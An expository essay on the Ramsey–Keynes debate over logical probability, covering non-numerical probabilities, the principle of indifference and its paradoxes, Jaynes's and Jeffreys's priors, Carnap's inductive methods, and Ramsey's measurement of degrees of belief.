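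The two pairs of colour propositions are more awkward for Keynes. He could reply that the probability is non-numerical, since nothing in "That is red" divides the possibilities into equal cases. Ramsey foresaw this reply and thought that a relation about which we can say so little would be of little use to science, and that a sceptic would hardly be persuaded it exists. He also thought the reply clashed with ordinary reasoning from experience. Suppose we know that something is round and have a billion reports of other things that are both round and red. Anyone who trusts induction will agree that this evidence gives "This is red" a probability comparable with numbers. If the probability is comparable with no number at first, then as we collect the reports one by one it must suddenly become comparable at some point, perhaps at the 233rd report, and Ramsey found that hard to believe.

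In Keynes's diagram of branching paths, a probability without a number can still have numerical limits. This suggests an answer that Ramsey did not discuss. Before any reports come in, we might be able to say only that the probability of "This is red" is less than 99/100. After a few reports, we might also be able to say that it is greater than 1/100, after more that it is greater than 1/10, and eventually that it is greater than 1/2. Comparison would thus become possible gradually. Each gain would still occur at some particular report, but this is not a special problem for Keynes, because even if every probability has a number, some particular report takes the probability of "This is red" past 1/2.

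### The carpet and Napoleon

Another possible answer is that some pairs of propositions have no probability relation. Ramsey himself had argued this in 1922, using the pair "My carpet is blue" and "Napoleon was a great general". Keynes's first axiom requires that there be a probability that the carpet is blue, given only that Napoleon was a great general. Ramsey said putting it at 1/2 leads to contradictions. He didn't spell them out, but the carpet might equally well be red or green, and three incompatible colours can't each have a probability of 1/2. Keynes would have concluded that the probability is non-numerical, but Ramsey concluded that there isn't one, because a logical relation of this kind can hold only between propositions that have some connection. He thought Keynes had made probabilities look harder to measure than they are by including such pairs.

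Franklin sides with Ramsey here, although he is defending the logical view. He says that no number exists for the probability that the moon is made of green cheese, given that the CIA murdered Marilyn Monroe. He thinks of probability as partial entailment, and one proposition can't partly entail another that has nothing to do with it. A defender of the logical view could say the same about "This is red" and "That is blue". But Franklin also writes of the probability of a hypothesis given a tautology, which is a statement that is true whatever the facts, such as "it is raining or it is not". A tautology is as irrelevant to the colour of a carpet as a statement about Napoleon is. If the carpet has some probability of being blue given a tautology, it is hard to see why it should have none given a statement about Napoleon.

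Brady believes the carpet example does not refute Keynes, because Keynes never held the view Ramsey attributed to him. He states that the *Treatise* contains no such axiom, and that Keynes's theory covers only pairs in which one proposition is relevant evidence for the other. The first claim is wrong, because Keynes wrote under the first of his preliminary axioms that "any conclusion *a* bears to any consistent premiss *h* one and only one relation". Brady reports that another recent reassessment, *Ramsey and Keynes revisited* (Gerrard, 2023), also accepts that Ramsey is technically right about the axiom.

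The second claim does not fit what Keynes says about irrelevance. He calls b irrelevant to a, on background evidence h, when

a/(b and h) = a/h

For Keynes, adding an irrelevant proposition to the evidence leaves the probability as it was. This requires a probability both before and after the addition, so irrelevance could not be the absence of a probability.

Brady's reading has some support in the book's opening chapter, where Keynes says that a probability relation of degree α holds between h and a if knowing h justifies believing a to that degree. Knowing about Napoleon does not seem to justify any particular degree of belief about a carpet. But in the chapter on measurement, Keynes considers whether some arguments have no probability at all. He answers that even when we can find no number, it would be difficult to maintain that no logical relation holds, and that whether to call the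 relation a probability is partly a matter of definition. So he had considered the position Brady attributes to him and had not adopted it. A version of his theory with the axiom restricted to connected propositions might well be better than the one he published, and Ramsey had recommended much the same change.

Brady also objects that the examples in "Truth and Probability" pair unrelated propositions, but this objection is less successful. He treats "This is red" and "This is round" as unrelated, overlooking the billion round red things that Ramsey included in the evidence to connect them. He also says that "This is red" and "That is blue" are unrelated, so by his own account "This is red" has no probability given "That is blue". Yet he then says that "This is red" is more probable given "That is red" than given "That is blue".

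### Consulting one's own confidence

Ramsey suggested that people estimate a probability by guessing how confident they would be given the evidence, not by perceiving a relation. He could find only four logical relations between the propositions "a is red" and "b is red": they have the same form, they have the same predicate, they are about different things, and each is independent of the other. None of these is a degree of probability. If somebody asked him what probability one proposition gave to the other, he would imagine that the first was all he knew and guess how confident he would then be of the second. His fourth argument generalises from this example.

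1. Nobody who estimates a probability simply contemplates the two propositions. He also considers how confident he is, or would be.
2. This explains why people can give estimates in everyday cases but not in the simplest logical ones.
3. An estimate of probability is therefore better understood as a judgement about confidence than as the perception of a logical relation.

The two premises could be true and the conclusion still false. Students of logic often test an argument by trying to imagine its premises true and its conclusion false, though its validity doesn't depend on what they can imagine. Consulting our own confidence might likewise be how we find out what the evidence supports. Keynes had little reason to be surprised by Ramsey's observation, since he thought we can describe degrees of the probability relation only by the degrees of belief they justify.

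Ramsey's account of his own procedure includes a further step that fits this reply. After guessing how confident he would be, he might remark that he was only a fool, consider what a wise man would think, and call that the degree of probability. Someone who corrects himself this way is evidently trying to be right about something besides his own state of mind. Ramsey thought he could explain the correction without Keynes's relation, and he returned to it at the end of the essay.

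The comparison with the cook has a weakness, however. We trust the tongue partly because a chemist can confirm what the tasters report by measuring the salt. Nobody has an independent way to measure evidential support. In the case of Tex we can compare our confidence with a proportion, but only someone who already believes that the two should match will regard this as a check. Ramsey's observation is therefore compatible with the logical view, but it makes that view harder to support by introspection. Keynes had said that the notion of probability presents itself to the mind as something new and independent, whereas Ramsey examined the same process and found a guess about how sure he would be.

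### The surveyor and the mist

Ramsey's last argument concerns the passage in which Keynes makes probability "relative to human powers", so that people with limited logical insight can still be guided by it. Ramsey thought this passage could not be reconciled with Keynes's other commitments.

1. Exactly one probability relation holds between a conclusion and a consistent body of evidence.
2. For a conclusion that we reach by argument, a degree of belief is rational only if we know that the corresponding relation holds.
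3. Nobody can know something false.
4. So if the one true relation is beyond our powers, no degree of belief in that conclusion is rational for us on that evidence.

Yet Keynes wanted some degree of belief to be rational for us even then. Ramsey suspected that he had slipped into a different theory, in which ordinary logical relations justify degrees of belief. For example, the evidence might be a thousand instances of a generalisation and the conclusion one more instance. Anyone can recognise that relation, and under such a theory Keynes could reasonably insist that the relation be one human beings can grasp. Ramsey considered this theory more plausible than Keynes's official one, but he rejected it because he thought any decision about which relations justify which degrees of belief would be arbitrary.

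Keynes has a partial defence in his second chapter, where he distinguishes the relation between propositions from the degree of rational belief that a person derives from knowing it, though he calls both "probability". Perhaps only the degree of belief is relative to human powers. But this doesn't tell us which degree of belief is rational for someone who can't see the relation. She could reason from a smaller body of evidence whose bearing she can see, as the judge in the beauty contest case did when he ignored the plaintiff's success in her district.

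The arithmetical conjecture whose proof is too long for anyone to take in shows the problem with this. The axioms make the conjecture certain, and Keynes proves that adding consistent premises can't make it less so. To treat it as merely probable, a mathematician would have to leave the axioms out of her evidence and reason only from the cases people have checked. Her rational degree of belief would then depend on only part of what she knows, whereas Keynes took "the probability" of something, in ordinary speech, to depend on all of it.

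Ramsey had attacked the same passage in 1922 with a different argument. He wrote that we are concerned with the relation that actually holds between two propositions, which we perceive through insight that may be imperfect. If the risk of error means that we should speak only of the relation we have reason to suppose holds, the same caution should apply to every subject. We could never assert that it is raining, only that we have reason to suppose so. Our evidence about our own reasoning might be faulty too, so we could say only that we have reason to suppose that we have reason to suppose it, and so on without end.

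Ramsey compared Keynes to a surveyor who fears that his estimates of mountains' heights may be wrong, and so declares that heights are relative to surveyors' instruments. When he comes to a mountain hidden in mist, he gives it a non-numerical height because he can't see whether it is taller or shorter than the others.

The comparison is fairer to Keynes's remarks about human powers than to his belief in non-numerical probabilities. The surveyor can measure the hidden mountain once the mist clears, but for Keynes, new evidence gives the conclusion a different probability instead of revealing the old one. Only better reasoning from the same evidence could correspond to the mist clearing, and he knew of no method by which it would produce a number for the walker's chance of rain. We also know what it is for a hidden mountain to have a height, because we have measured others. Ramsey was right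 that failing to find a number does not prove that there is none, but he gave no positive reason to think that there always is one.

The surveyor analogy also weakens Ramsey's later argument from disagreement. Surveyors looking at one mountain through mist will report different heights, but it would be rash to conclude that none of them can see it. In the same way, people with imperfect insight into probability relations would often disagree about them. In 1922 Ramsey thought it "surely obvious" that a probability may have a numerical value that we are unable to assign. If so, he was not entitled to assume in 1926 that people who perceived the relations would largely agree. For a long time, few readers probably compared the 1922 review with the 1926 essay. The philosopher D. H. Mellor, who had edited Ramsey's papers, assumed that the essay superseded the review and did not read it until Braithwaite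 gave him a copy. He found important comments in it that are missing from the essay, and a philosophy journal reprinted it in 1989.

Ramsey changed his mind between the review and 1926, so he did not contradict himself. In the review he was mostly trying to improve Keynes's theory. He offered a more careful version of the rule for equally probable alternatives, which he thought would work for dice, coins and cards. He denied only that there is a probability in certain other cases, such as the density of a substance when we know only its limits. At the end he said that Keynes might be wrong in his fundamental conception of probability, but for a technical reason concerning the definition of "random". By 1926 he doubted that there was any mountain behind the mist, that is, that probability relations existed at all. A defender of Keynes can still use Ramsey's earlier point, which is good whether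 or not he went on believing it.

Poor insight into probability relations does not explain everything, though. Insight should be clearest in the simplest cases, so people with even a moderate amount of it should be able to say something definite about the relation between "This is red" and "That is red". The argument from the simplest pairs is therefore more damaging than the argument from disagreement. Keynes's theory also requires the believer to *know* the relation, and perceiving it dimly is not enough. If our insight is usually poor, the relations may exist but seldom make anyone's degree of belief rational. Keynes had made probability relative to human powers to avoid that result.

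## Prior probabilities and the principle of indifference

Even if people can perceive probability relations, Keynes still has to explain where a calculation starts. When probabilities are numbers, his multiplication law can be rearranged as

a/(b and h) = (a and b)/h ÷ b/h

The left side is the probability of a once we have learned b, and both terms on the right are probabilities we had before learning it. But h also consists of things that somebody once learned, so we can remove each of them by the same step. We end with probabilities that depend only on logic and the meanings of words. Experience can't supply these, because any experience would be one more item to remove. So if the evidence alone is to determine what everyone should believe, logic has to determine the starting probabilities as well.

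### How much depends on the prior

Two people can agree about how strong a piece of evidence is and still reach very different conclusions because their priors differ. Evidence might, for example, be ten times as probable if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. For someone whose prior is 1/1000, it changes the odds from 1 to 999 to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent. For someone whose prior is 1/10, it changes the odds from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, or about 53 per cent. The second person now thinks the hypothesis more likely than not, while the first still thinks it almost certainly false. Two more independent pieces of evidence of equal strength would bring the first person to just over 50 per cent and the second to just over 99. Enough shared evidence will often lead people with different priors to similar probabilities, under conditions that later personalists worked out, but this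 may take far more evidence than anyone has.

A prior probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. This mattered to Keynes because his justification of induction needed a prior above zero for the assumption that there are a limited number of basic properties. Broad asked how anyone could know that the assumption has such a prior, while Ramsey objected in 1922 to the assumption itself. If a "property" is anything that can be true of a thing, finitely many basic properties can be combined to define only finitely many classes of things. But n things form 2ⁿ classes, so the number of classes is finite only if the number of things is. Read literally, Keynes's theory therefore made ordinary induction rational only if the prior probability that the universe contains finitely many things is above zero. Keynes could have avoided this by defining "property" more narrowly, but he would then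 have had to supply the definition.

### Keynes's restriction to indivisible alternatives

The traditional source of prior probabilities is the principle of indifference, the rule that alternatives are equally probable if the evidence gives no reason to choose between them. Keynes needed it for every numerical probability, but he thought its usual formulation led to contradictions.

Suppose we know nothing about the size or population of any country. The principle of indifference then makes a man as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France. So he is twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we compare the British Isles with France directly, the principle makes them equally likely. Keynes did not think that knowing the names of a region's parts was evidence that more people lived there. Anyone who lists possible futures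 for AI and divides the probability evenly between them faces the same problem.

In another of Keynes's examples, two cards from different packs lie face down on a table. You turn one over and it is black. Most people would put the chance that the other is black at 1/2, which treats the four combinations of colours as equally probable. Textbooks of the time instead treated three possibilities as equally probable: both black, both red, or one of each. A black card is twice as likely to turn up if both are black as if only one is, so the probability that the other is black becomes 2/3. The principle of indifference, as usually stated, does not favour either answer.

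Keynes made two changes. First, he required the relevant evidence to be symmetrical between the alternatives. There are two ways to get one card of each colour and only one way to get two blacks, so the three possibilities in the textbook method are not symmetrical, and 1/2 is the right answer. Applying this requirement takes a judgement about what is relevant, which Keynes thought no rule could replace. If we draw a ball from an urn by hand, its colour seems irrelevant to whether we will draw it. If we use a magnet, and know that the black balls are iron and the white ones tin, colour is highly relevant.

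Second, the alternatives have to be indivisible. An alternative is divisible if our evidence allows us to split it into two others of the same form that are both possible and incompatible with each other. "He lives in the British Isles" splits into "he lives in Great Britain" and "he lives in Ireland", so we can't apply the principle to it and "he lives in France". If we define "country" so that no country contains another, the principle applies again. The restriction also rules out the common argument that something has an even chance because it will either happen or not, since a proposition and its negation are not a pair of indivisible alternatives of the same form.

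The principle is harder to apply to continuous quantities, since any stretch of a line contains shorter stretches. Keynes proposed dividing the line into a definite number of segments of equal length and asking which segment a point is in. Half a segment is not a segment of that length, so these alternatives do not split into others of the same form. He therefore thought one could safely apply the principle and treat them as equally probable.

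### Density and specific volume

Ramsey tried the same method on a different quantity. The specific volume of a substance is its volume per unit of mass, the reciprocal of its density, so a substance with a density of 2 has a specific volume of 1/2. Suppose we know only that the density of some substance lies between 1 and 3.

1. Divide the density range into two intervals of length 1. The density is then as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 3, so each interval has a probability of 1/2.
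2. What we know also tells us that the specific volume lies between 1/3 and 1. Divide that range into two intervals of length 1/3. The specific volume is as likely to lie between 1/3 and 2/3 as between 2/3 and 1.
3. A specific volume of 2/3 is a density of 3/2. So the density is as likely to lie between 1 and 3/2 as between 3/2 and 3.
4. The density now has a probability of 1/2 of lying between 1 and 2, and also a probability of 1/2 of lying between 1 and 3/2. That leaves no probability for the stretch between 3/2 and 2, though it makes up a quarter of the range on either scale.

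If we cut the range of specific volumes into four equal parts, three of them correspond to densities below 2, so the probability that the density is below 2 is 3/4. If we divide the range of densities equally instead, the probability is 1/2, although our information is the same.

Keynes had already discussed a version of this example, which he took from the German physiologist Johannes von Kries. Ramsey complained that Keynes "seems not to have noticed" that the example gets past his safeguards. This is unfair, because shortly before describing the method of equal segments, Keynes writes that the method cannot be used for density and specific volume, since there are no definite units for defining equal ranges. In his view, the two numbers are conventional ways of measuring one physical quality, and equal steps on a scale need not be equal steps in the quality.

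Ramsey was still right that the formal conditions do not exclude the case. "The density lies in the first interval of length 1" satisfies them as well as "the point lies in the first segment" does. Keynes has to add a judgement that lengths have natural units and densities don't, and he gives no general test for this. Even with lengths, the judgement can be difficult. If a lamp turning on a pivot a metre from a long wall stops somewhere, we can describe the spot of light by its distance along the wall or by the angle of the beam, and equal distances do not correspond to equal angles.

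Ramsey proposed a repair using the idea of a *determinable*, which he took from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. Colour is a determinable, and red is a determinate form of it. Red can be made more specific, as scarlet, but a completely exact shade cannot. Ramsey called a form that cannot be made more specific an absolute determinate. In his version, the principle applies when the evidence makes it certain that a subject has one of a *finite* number of absolute determinates under a single determinable, and is symmetrical between them. This covers the face a die shows and the identity of a card, but not the position of a point on a line, because a line has infinitely many points. Ramsey thought that any principle for infinite cases would lead to a contradiction like the one about density, and he concluded that "in such cases there is no probability".

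That conclusion goes too far. The evidence makes it certain that the density is less than 4, so it bears some logical relation to conclusions about the density. It also seems clear that the density is less likely to lie between 1 and 3/2 than between 1 and 2, since the second range includes all of the first and more. Keynes's non-numerical probabilities allow this comparison, which would make no sense if neither conclusion had a probability. Ramsey's example shows only that the principle of indifference does not supply the number. His repair is also of little use outside games of chance, because a scientific theory and its rivals rarely form a finite list of absolute determinates.

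### Ramsey's claim that the question is "meaningless"

By 1926 Ramsey had stopped trying to improve the principle of indifference, and "Truth and Probability" removed it from formal logic. Logicians do not tell people which premises to accept, only what follows from the premises they have, and Ramsey thought the theory of probability should work the same way. A man may begin with any expectation he likes of drawing a white ball from an urn, and the theory shows only which further expectations he must have to be consistent. Ramsey considered removing the principle a great advantage because he thought it fairly clear that nobody could state purely logical conditions under which it is valid.

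Ramsey also addressed the regress to ever earlier probabilities. One could in principle work backwards from a person's present opinions to the initial degrees of belief behind them. He expected natural selection to have produced these, with a general tendency to favour simpler alternatives, but he thought it "meaningless" to ask whether they were logically justified. If philosophers had to approve one set of initial beliefs, he remarked, the best would be certainty about everything that is in fact true, which Keynes's side clearly did not mean. Another possible starting point is to give equal weight to every row of Wittgenstein's truth tables. Ramsey rejected this because it gives no justification for induction, as even a thousand white balls would not make the next one more likely to be white.

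The density example refutes one rule for assigning starting probabilities, but it does not establish that the question of which ones are justified is meaningless. Suppose a man who knows only that a die has six faces is 99 per cent confident that it will show a four. He need not be breaking any law of probability, but he would understand us if we asked what justified his confidence, and "nothing" would be an embarrassing answer. Ramsey could reply that we are asking how well the man's habits of expectation work, which is not a question of logic. To refute Ramsey, a defender of the logical view needs to produce a rule that fixes starting probabilities without contradiction.

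### Rules that survive a change of scale

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes thought that such rules existed. His *Prior Probabilities* (1968) began from the requirement that if we know the same things about two problems beforehand, we should assign them the same priors. He thought it psychologically impossible to disagree with this, though he knew that personalists did.

When there is a finite list of possibilities, he recommended choosing the probabilities that maximise the quantity

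H = −Σ p log p

subject to whatever we know. H is the *entropy* of the probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If we know nothing but the list, the method makes all the possibilities equally probable, so it agrees with Ramsey's repaired principle for dice and cards. If we also know an average, such as the mean score of a die over many throws, the method tilts the probabilities just enough to match it. The information has to be of a kind that we can check a proposed set of probabilities against. Jaynes admitted that he could do nothing with being told that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a quantity might exceed 100, even though Jones's opinion might be relevant. A good deal of ordinary evidence resembles Jones's pleasure more than it resembles an average.

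For continuous quantities Jaynes built on a rule that the Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had proposed in the 1930s. If a quantity σ must be positive and we know nothing else about it, Jeffreys made its probability density proportional to 1/σ. Equal ratios then have equal probabilities, so σ is as likely to lie between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4. Applied to Ramsey's substance, the rule makes the probability that the density lies between 1 and 2

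ln 2 / ln 3 ≈ 0.63

In terms of specific volume, the same outcome is a value between 1/2 and 1 in a range from 1/3 to 1. The ratios are unchanged, so the answer is again 0.63. The contradiction between density and volume disappears, so Ramsey was wrong to think no principle could avoid it.

Jeffreys's rule works here because it gives consistent answers whenever we replace a quantity with one of its powers, and a reciprocal is a power. Other replacements can change the answer. If we apply the rule to the density minus 1/2, which is also positive, the probability is ln 3 / ln 5, or about 0.68. Jaynes accepted that no formula could keep its form under every such change, and thought we should ask which quantities a given formula applies to.

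His answer uses two observers who want to estimate the rate λ of some process, such as radioactive decay. Their watches run at different speeds, so a rate that the first calls λ is qλ for the second. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same function f for their priors. But they are also describing the same process, so their priors have to match after the conversion from λ to qλ. Together these conditions require that

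f(λ) = q f(qλ)

for every q, and only f(λ) = constant/λ satisfies this. Jeffreys's rule is therefore right for a quantity when changing the unit of measurement leaves what we know about it unchanged. That the quantity is positive is not enough. Density plausibly meets the condition, apart from the known limits, while "density minus 1/2" does not, since subtracting 1/2 privileges one unit.

Over an unlimited range, the probabilities that 1/λ assigns add up to infinity instead of 1. Jaynes took this as a sign that complete ignorance is an idealisation, because in any earthly problem we know enough for a change from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy to make a difference.

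This is the logical view's best answer to Ramsey for continuous quantities, but he could accept every step of it. The argument shows that if a person regards the problem as the same in any units, consistency requires the prior 1/λ. Ramsey never denied that consistency could have surprising consequences; his objection was that logic does not determine which problems to regard as the same.

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, derived a more general rule in a different way, starting from what he called a law of chance, a formula for how probable each possible observation is, given the value of the unknown quantity. In modern terms, the prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the observations distinguish nearby values of the quantity. Jeffreys showed that, when the law is smooth enough,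 this prior does not depend on how we express the unknown quantity. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited*, point out that Jeffreys also used measures of the divergence between probability distributions to construct priors for testing hypotheses.

Ramsey's problem contains no law of chance, so the 1946 rule gives no answer until we specify how we will measure the density, and the answer then depends on the instrument. If its typical error is a fixed amount of density, the prior is even over densities, and the probability of a density below 2 is 1/2. If the error is a fixed amount of specific volume, the probability is 3/4, and if it is a fixed percentage, the probability is 0.63. This is awkward for the logical view, because the design of an instrument doesn't seem to be evidence about the substance's density before we have taken a reading.

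### Random chords and watered wine

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous puzzle about indifference in 1889. He asked how likely a chord drawn at random across a circle is to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The answer is 1/2 if the chord's distance from the centre is equally likely to take any value, 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random on the circumference, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle.

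Keynes thought the puzzle contained three different problems, because a chord is the limit of a thin strip and the three methods use strips of different shapes. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, argued that there is only one. He imagined tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. The puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so any definite answer must stay the same if the circle grows or shifts slightly. Choosing the ends at random fails both tests, and choosing the midpoint at random fails the second. Only the first method passes both, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the predicted distribution.

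The straw-throwing experiment confirms Jaynes's calculation only for thrown straws. Someone who picks two points on the rim by spinning a pointer twice, then joins them, has also drawn a random chord. She will get a long chord a third of the time, and she has no reason to care what would happen on a neighbouring circle. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the principle of indifference*, Shackel argues that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox: distinguishing several problems, or showing that the original problem is well posed. He takes the philosopher Louis Marinoff as the main recent example of the first and Jaynes of the second, and argues that Marinoff's attempt fails. Keynes's treatment resembles Marinoff's. Even if that strategy succeeds, it does not answer the question as Bertrand asked it. Jaynes does answer it, but only after deciding that a random chord is something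 like a straw thrown from a distance.

Jaynes named a puzzle that his method might be unable to solve. Suppose a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. If the proportion of wine is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1, the probability is 1/2. If instead the ratio of water to wine is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/3, because the mixture is at least three-quarters wine when that ratio is 1/3 or less. A change of units doesn't help, because both quantities are pure numbers. Jaynes suggested that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries at once. Ramsey had said something similar about infinite cases in 1922, though Jaynes limited the claim to some of them.

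### Carnap's family of methods

Learning from repeated trials raises the same problem. Suppose one sample of an unlabelled compound dissolves in water. If every value of the unknown chance of dissolving is equally probable at the start, as Laplace assumed, the probability that the next sample dissolves is only 2/3. Jaynes thought that any chemist would rightly be almost certain that the next sample would dissolve, and he derived a prior that puts far more weight on the extremes, where all samples dissolve or none do. He kept Laplace's prior for cases in which we already know that both results are possible.

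Rudolf Carnap, the German-born philosopher who did most to revive the logical view after Keynes, brought such rules together in *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952). If there are k possible kinds of result, and s of the n results so far are of one kind, he made the probability that the next is of that kind

(s + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly we learn. Suppose we have drawn three white balls in a row from a very large urn that may hold both white and black ones. With λ = 0 we follow the observed proportion and become certain that the next ball will be white, much as with Jaynes's prior. With λ = 2 we get Laplace's rule and a probability of 4/5. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2, and in the limit we learn nothing, as in Wittgenstein's system and on the assumption that each ball is independently as likely to be white as black. Every value of λ is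 consistent with the laws of probability, and Carnap did not claim that logic determines which one to use. He compared an inductive method to an instrument, which people may change if they are dissatisfied with its performance.

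## Ramsey's degrees of belief and the probability laws as rules of consistency

All of Carnap's methods obey the laws of probability, and neither Keynes nor Ramsey doubted that rational degrees of belief obey them whenever those degrees are numerical. Ramsey wanted to explain why. In *Truth and Probability* he argued that we first need to know what a degree of belief is, because telling someone she ought to believe something to degree 2/3 doesn't help if she has no idea what that would involve. He thought that a degree of belief, like a time interval, has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it.

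### Feeling sure and acting on it

Ramsey thought it was plainly false that the degree of a belief is the strength of an accompanying feeling of conviction, because we have hardly any feeling about the things we are surest of. Most people who walk across a room, for example, are certain that the floor will hold but feel nothing about it.

He added that such feelings would give the wrong kind of scale even if we could measure them. He assumed that the unit would have to be the smallest difference a person can notice. The steps from 1/3 to 1/2 and from 2/3 to 5/6 are equal on the probability scale, but there is no reason to expect them to contain the same number of noticeable changes in feeling. A belief of degree 1/3 is much more clearly connected with action, since someone who holds it would accept a bet at 2 to 1.

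Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks that Ramsey was too quick to reject measuring belief by the intensity of feeling. In 1921 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had studied at Cambridge, published a theory of how to measure the intensity of sensations such as loudness that allowed for differences too small to notice. Ramsey doesn't mention it. Wiener's methods might produce a respectable scale of feelings, but the belief that the floor will hold us would still rank near the bottom, because we hold it firmly with almost no feeling.

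Ramsey instead took the degree of a belief to be, roughly, how far we are prepared to act on it. A belief can be strong even if its owner never has occasion to act on it, just as arsenic left in its bottle is still poisonous because it would kill anyone who swallowed it. He thought that when we ask ourselves how sure we are, we are judging what we would do in imaginary circumstances. Suppes complains that this identifies beliefs only by their effects and leaves their nature unknown, as the nature of electric current was to Victorian physicists. Ramsey had used the example of electricity in his own defence, since physicists could study currents without knowing what they were. He needed only a way to measure belief in order to explain the laws of probability.

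### The crossroads

Ramsey's first illustration is a walker at a crossroads. She thinks that one road is probably the right one and sets off along it, then sees a man in the fields who could tell her for certain. The surer she is of her road, the less far she will go to ask him. Let r be the value to her of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of walking a distance d to ask. If d is the furthest she would go, her degree of belief that she is on the right road is

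p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w)

Suppose the right destination is worth £100 to her and the wrong one £20, and every 100 yards across the fields costs her £2 worth of trouble. If she would go 800 yards to ask but no further, f(d) is £16 and p = 1 − 16/80 = 0.8. At that distance her two options are worth the same. If she carries on without asking, she can expect 0.8 × £100 + 0.2 × £20 = £84, and if she asks, she gets the £100 minus £16 of trouble, which is also £84. A walker who would go only 200 yards has a degree of belief of 0.95.

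The formula is useful only if we already know how much she values each destination and how much she minds the walk. Bets for money avoid some of the guesswork, and Ramsey thought the old method of measuring belief by the lowest odds a person will accept was "fundamentally sound". But an extra pound means less to a rich man than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change a person's opinion. He therefore looked for a way to measure values and beliefs together, using only a person's choices.

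### From choices to numbers

A choice depends on both belief and desire. Someone who takes an umbrella may think rain likely, or may just hate getting wet. To separate the two, Ramsey finds one proposition whose degree of belief can be inferred from a symmetry, uses it to measure desires, and then uses the desires to measure all other beliefs. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs this method in detail.

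Ramsey assumes throughout that people choose whatever has the greatest expected value. Take an option that gives outcome β if p is true and outcome γ if it is false. If a person believes p to degree b, and the Greek letters also stand for how much she values the outcomes, the option is worth

b × β + (1 − b) × γ

Ramsey imagines an experimenter whom the subject believes to have "the power of the Almighty". The experimenter offers the subject choices between whole possible courses of the world, and between options that yield one course if a proposition is true and another if it is false.

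1. *Find a proposition that she believes to degree 1/2.* It has to be *ethically neutral*, which means that she doesn't care whether it is true, either for itself or because it makes some other outcome better or worse. A coin toss in which she has no stake might do. Suppose she prefers α to β, but has no preference between "α if heads, β if tails" and "β if heads, α if tails". If she thought heads more likely, she would prefer the first option, and if she thought tails more likely, the second. So her degree of belief in heads is 1/2.
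2. *Use it to compare differences in value.* If she has no preference between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails", then α/2 + δ/2 = β/2 + γ/2, and so α − β = γ − δ. She prefers α to β by exactly as much as she prefers γ to δ. We can now build a scale by calling one outcome 0 and a better one 1, looking for an outcome halfway between them, then for outcomes halfway between those, and so on.
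3. *Use the scale to measure her belief in any other proposition p.* Find an outcome α that she values exactly as much as the option "β if p is true, γ if p is false". Her degree of belief in p is then

(α − γ)/(β − γ)

Suppose p is that it will rain tomorrow, and a person values β at 0.9 and γ at 0.1. If she values the option of getting β if it rains and γ if it doesn't as much as an outcome worth 0.7, she believes that it will rain to degree (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. The zero and the unit of the scale of value are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but they do not affect the ratio of two differences.

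Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, shows why the first step needs a neutral proposition. Suppose the outcomes are owning a puppy and owning a kitten, and the proposition is that puppies spread disease and kittens don't. A puppy is a worse prize if the proposition is true, so her choices depend on how the proposition affects the prizes as well as on how strongly she believes it. The third step avoids this problem even if rain matters to her a great deal, because β is a complete outcome that already includes the rain, and γ is one that already includes its absence.

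That solution requires an assumption, which Ramsey states in a footnote, that for any proposition and any value, there is a world of that value in which the proposition is true and another in which it is false. To prove that degrees of belief obey the addition law, we have to compare options with equally valuable prizes, so a prize worth 0.9 must be available whether or not it rains. Bradley finds that the assumption is necessary for this proof but inconsistent with the rest of Ramsey's framework. One conflict is that a proposition that completely describes a single world is true only in that world, which has only one value.

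Bradley replaces complete worlds with less specific propositions. He assumes that for any propositions P and Q, P can be combined with some further proposition so that the two together are exactly as desirable as Q. This means that however bad something usually is, we can imagine circumstances that would make it good. He considers this easy to defend, but a parent who thinks that no circumstances could make up for her child's death would disagree, and she doesn't seem inconsistent.

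### Why the laws follow

One law follows immediately from Ramsey's definition. The option "β if it rains, γ if it doesn't" is also the option "γ if it doesn't rain, β if it does", so the same choice measures her belief that it will stay dry:

(α − β)/(γ − β) = (0.7 − 0.9)/(0.1 − 0.9) = 0.25

Her degrees of belief in rain and in no rain add up to 1 whatever the values, but the definition presupposes this law, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* points out. The rule of expected value weights one outcome by b and the other by 1 − b, so anyone who accepts the rule has already accepted the law.

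Ramsey derived the remaining laws from the definition and eight axioms about preference, and claimed to have proved that they hold for any consistent set of degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on this claim. Some of the axioms seem to be requirements of consistency, such as the axiom that someone who values α and β equally, and β and γ equally, must value α and γ equally. Others only make the measurement possible. One requires an outcome exactly halfway in value between any two others, and therefore infinitely many outcomes. Someone who can't imagine a halfway outcome isn't being inconsistent.

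Ramsey gave a second argument in two sentences. If someone's degrees of belief broke the probability laws, his choices would depend on how we described the options to him, which would be absurd, and he "could have a book made against him by a cunning better". Philosophers now call such a set of bets a Dutch book. He would accept each bet at his own odds, but together they would lose him money whatever happened. De Finetti later made the argument precise.

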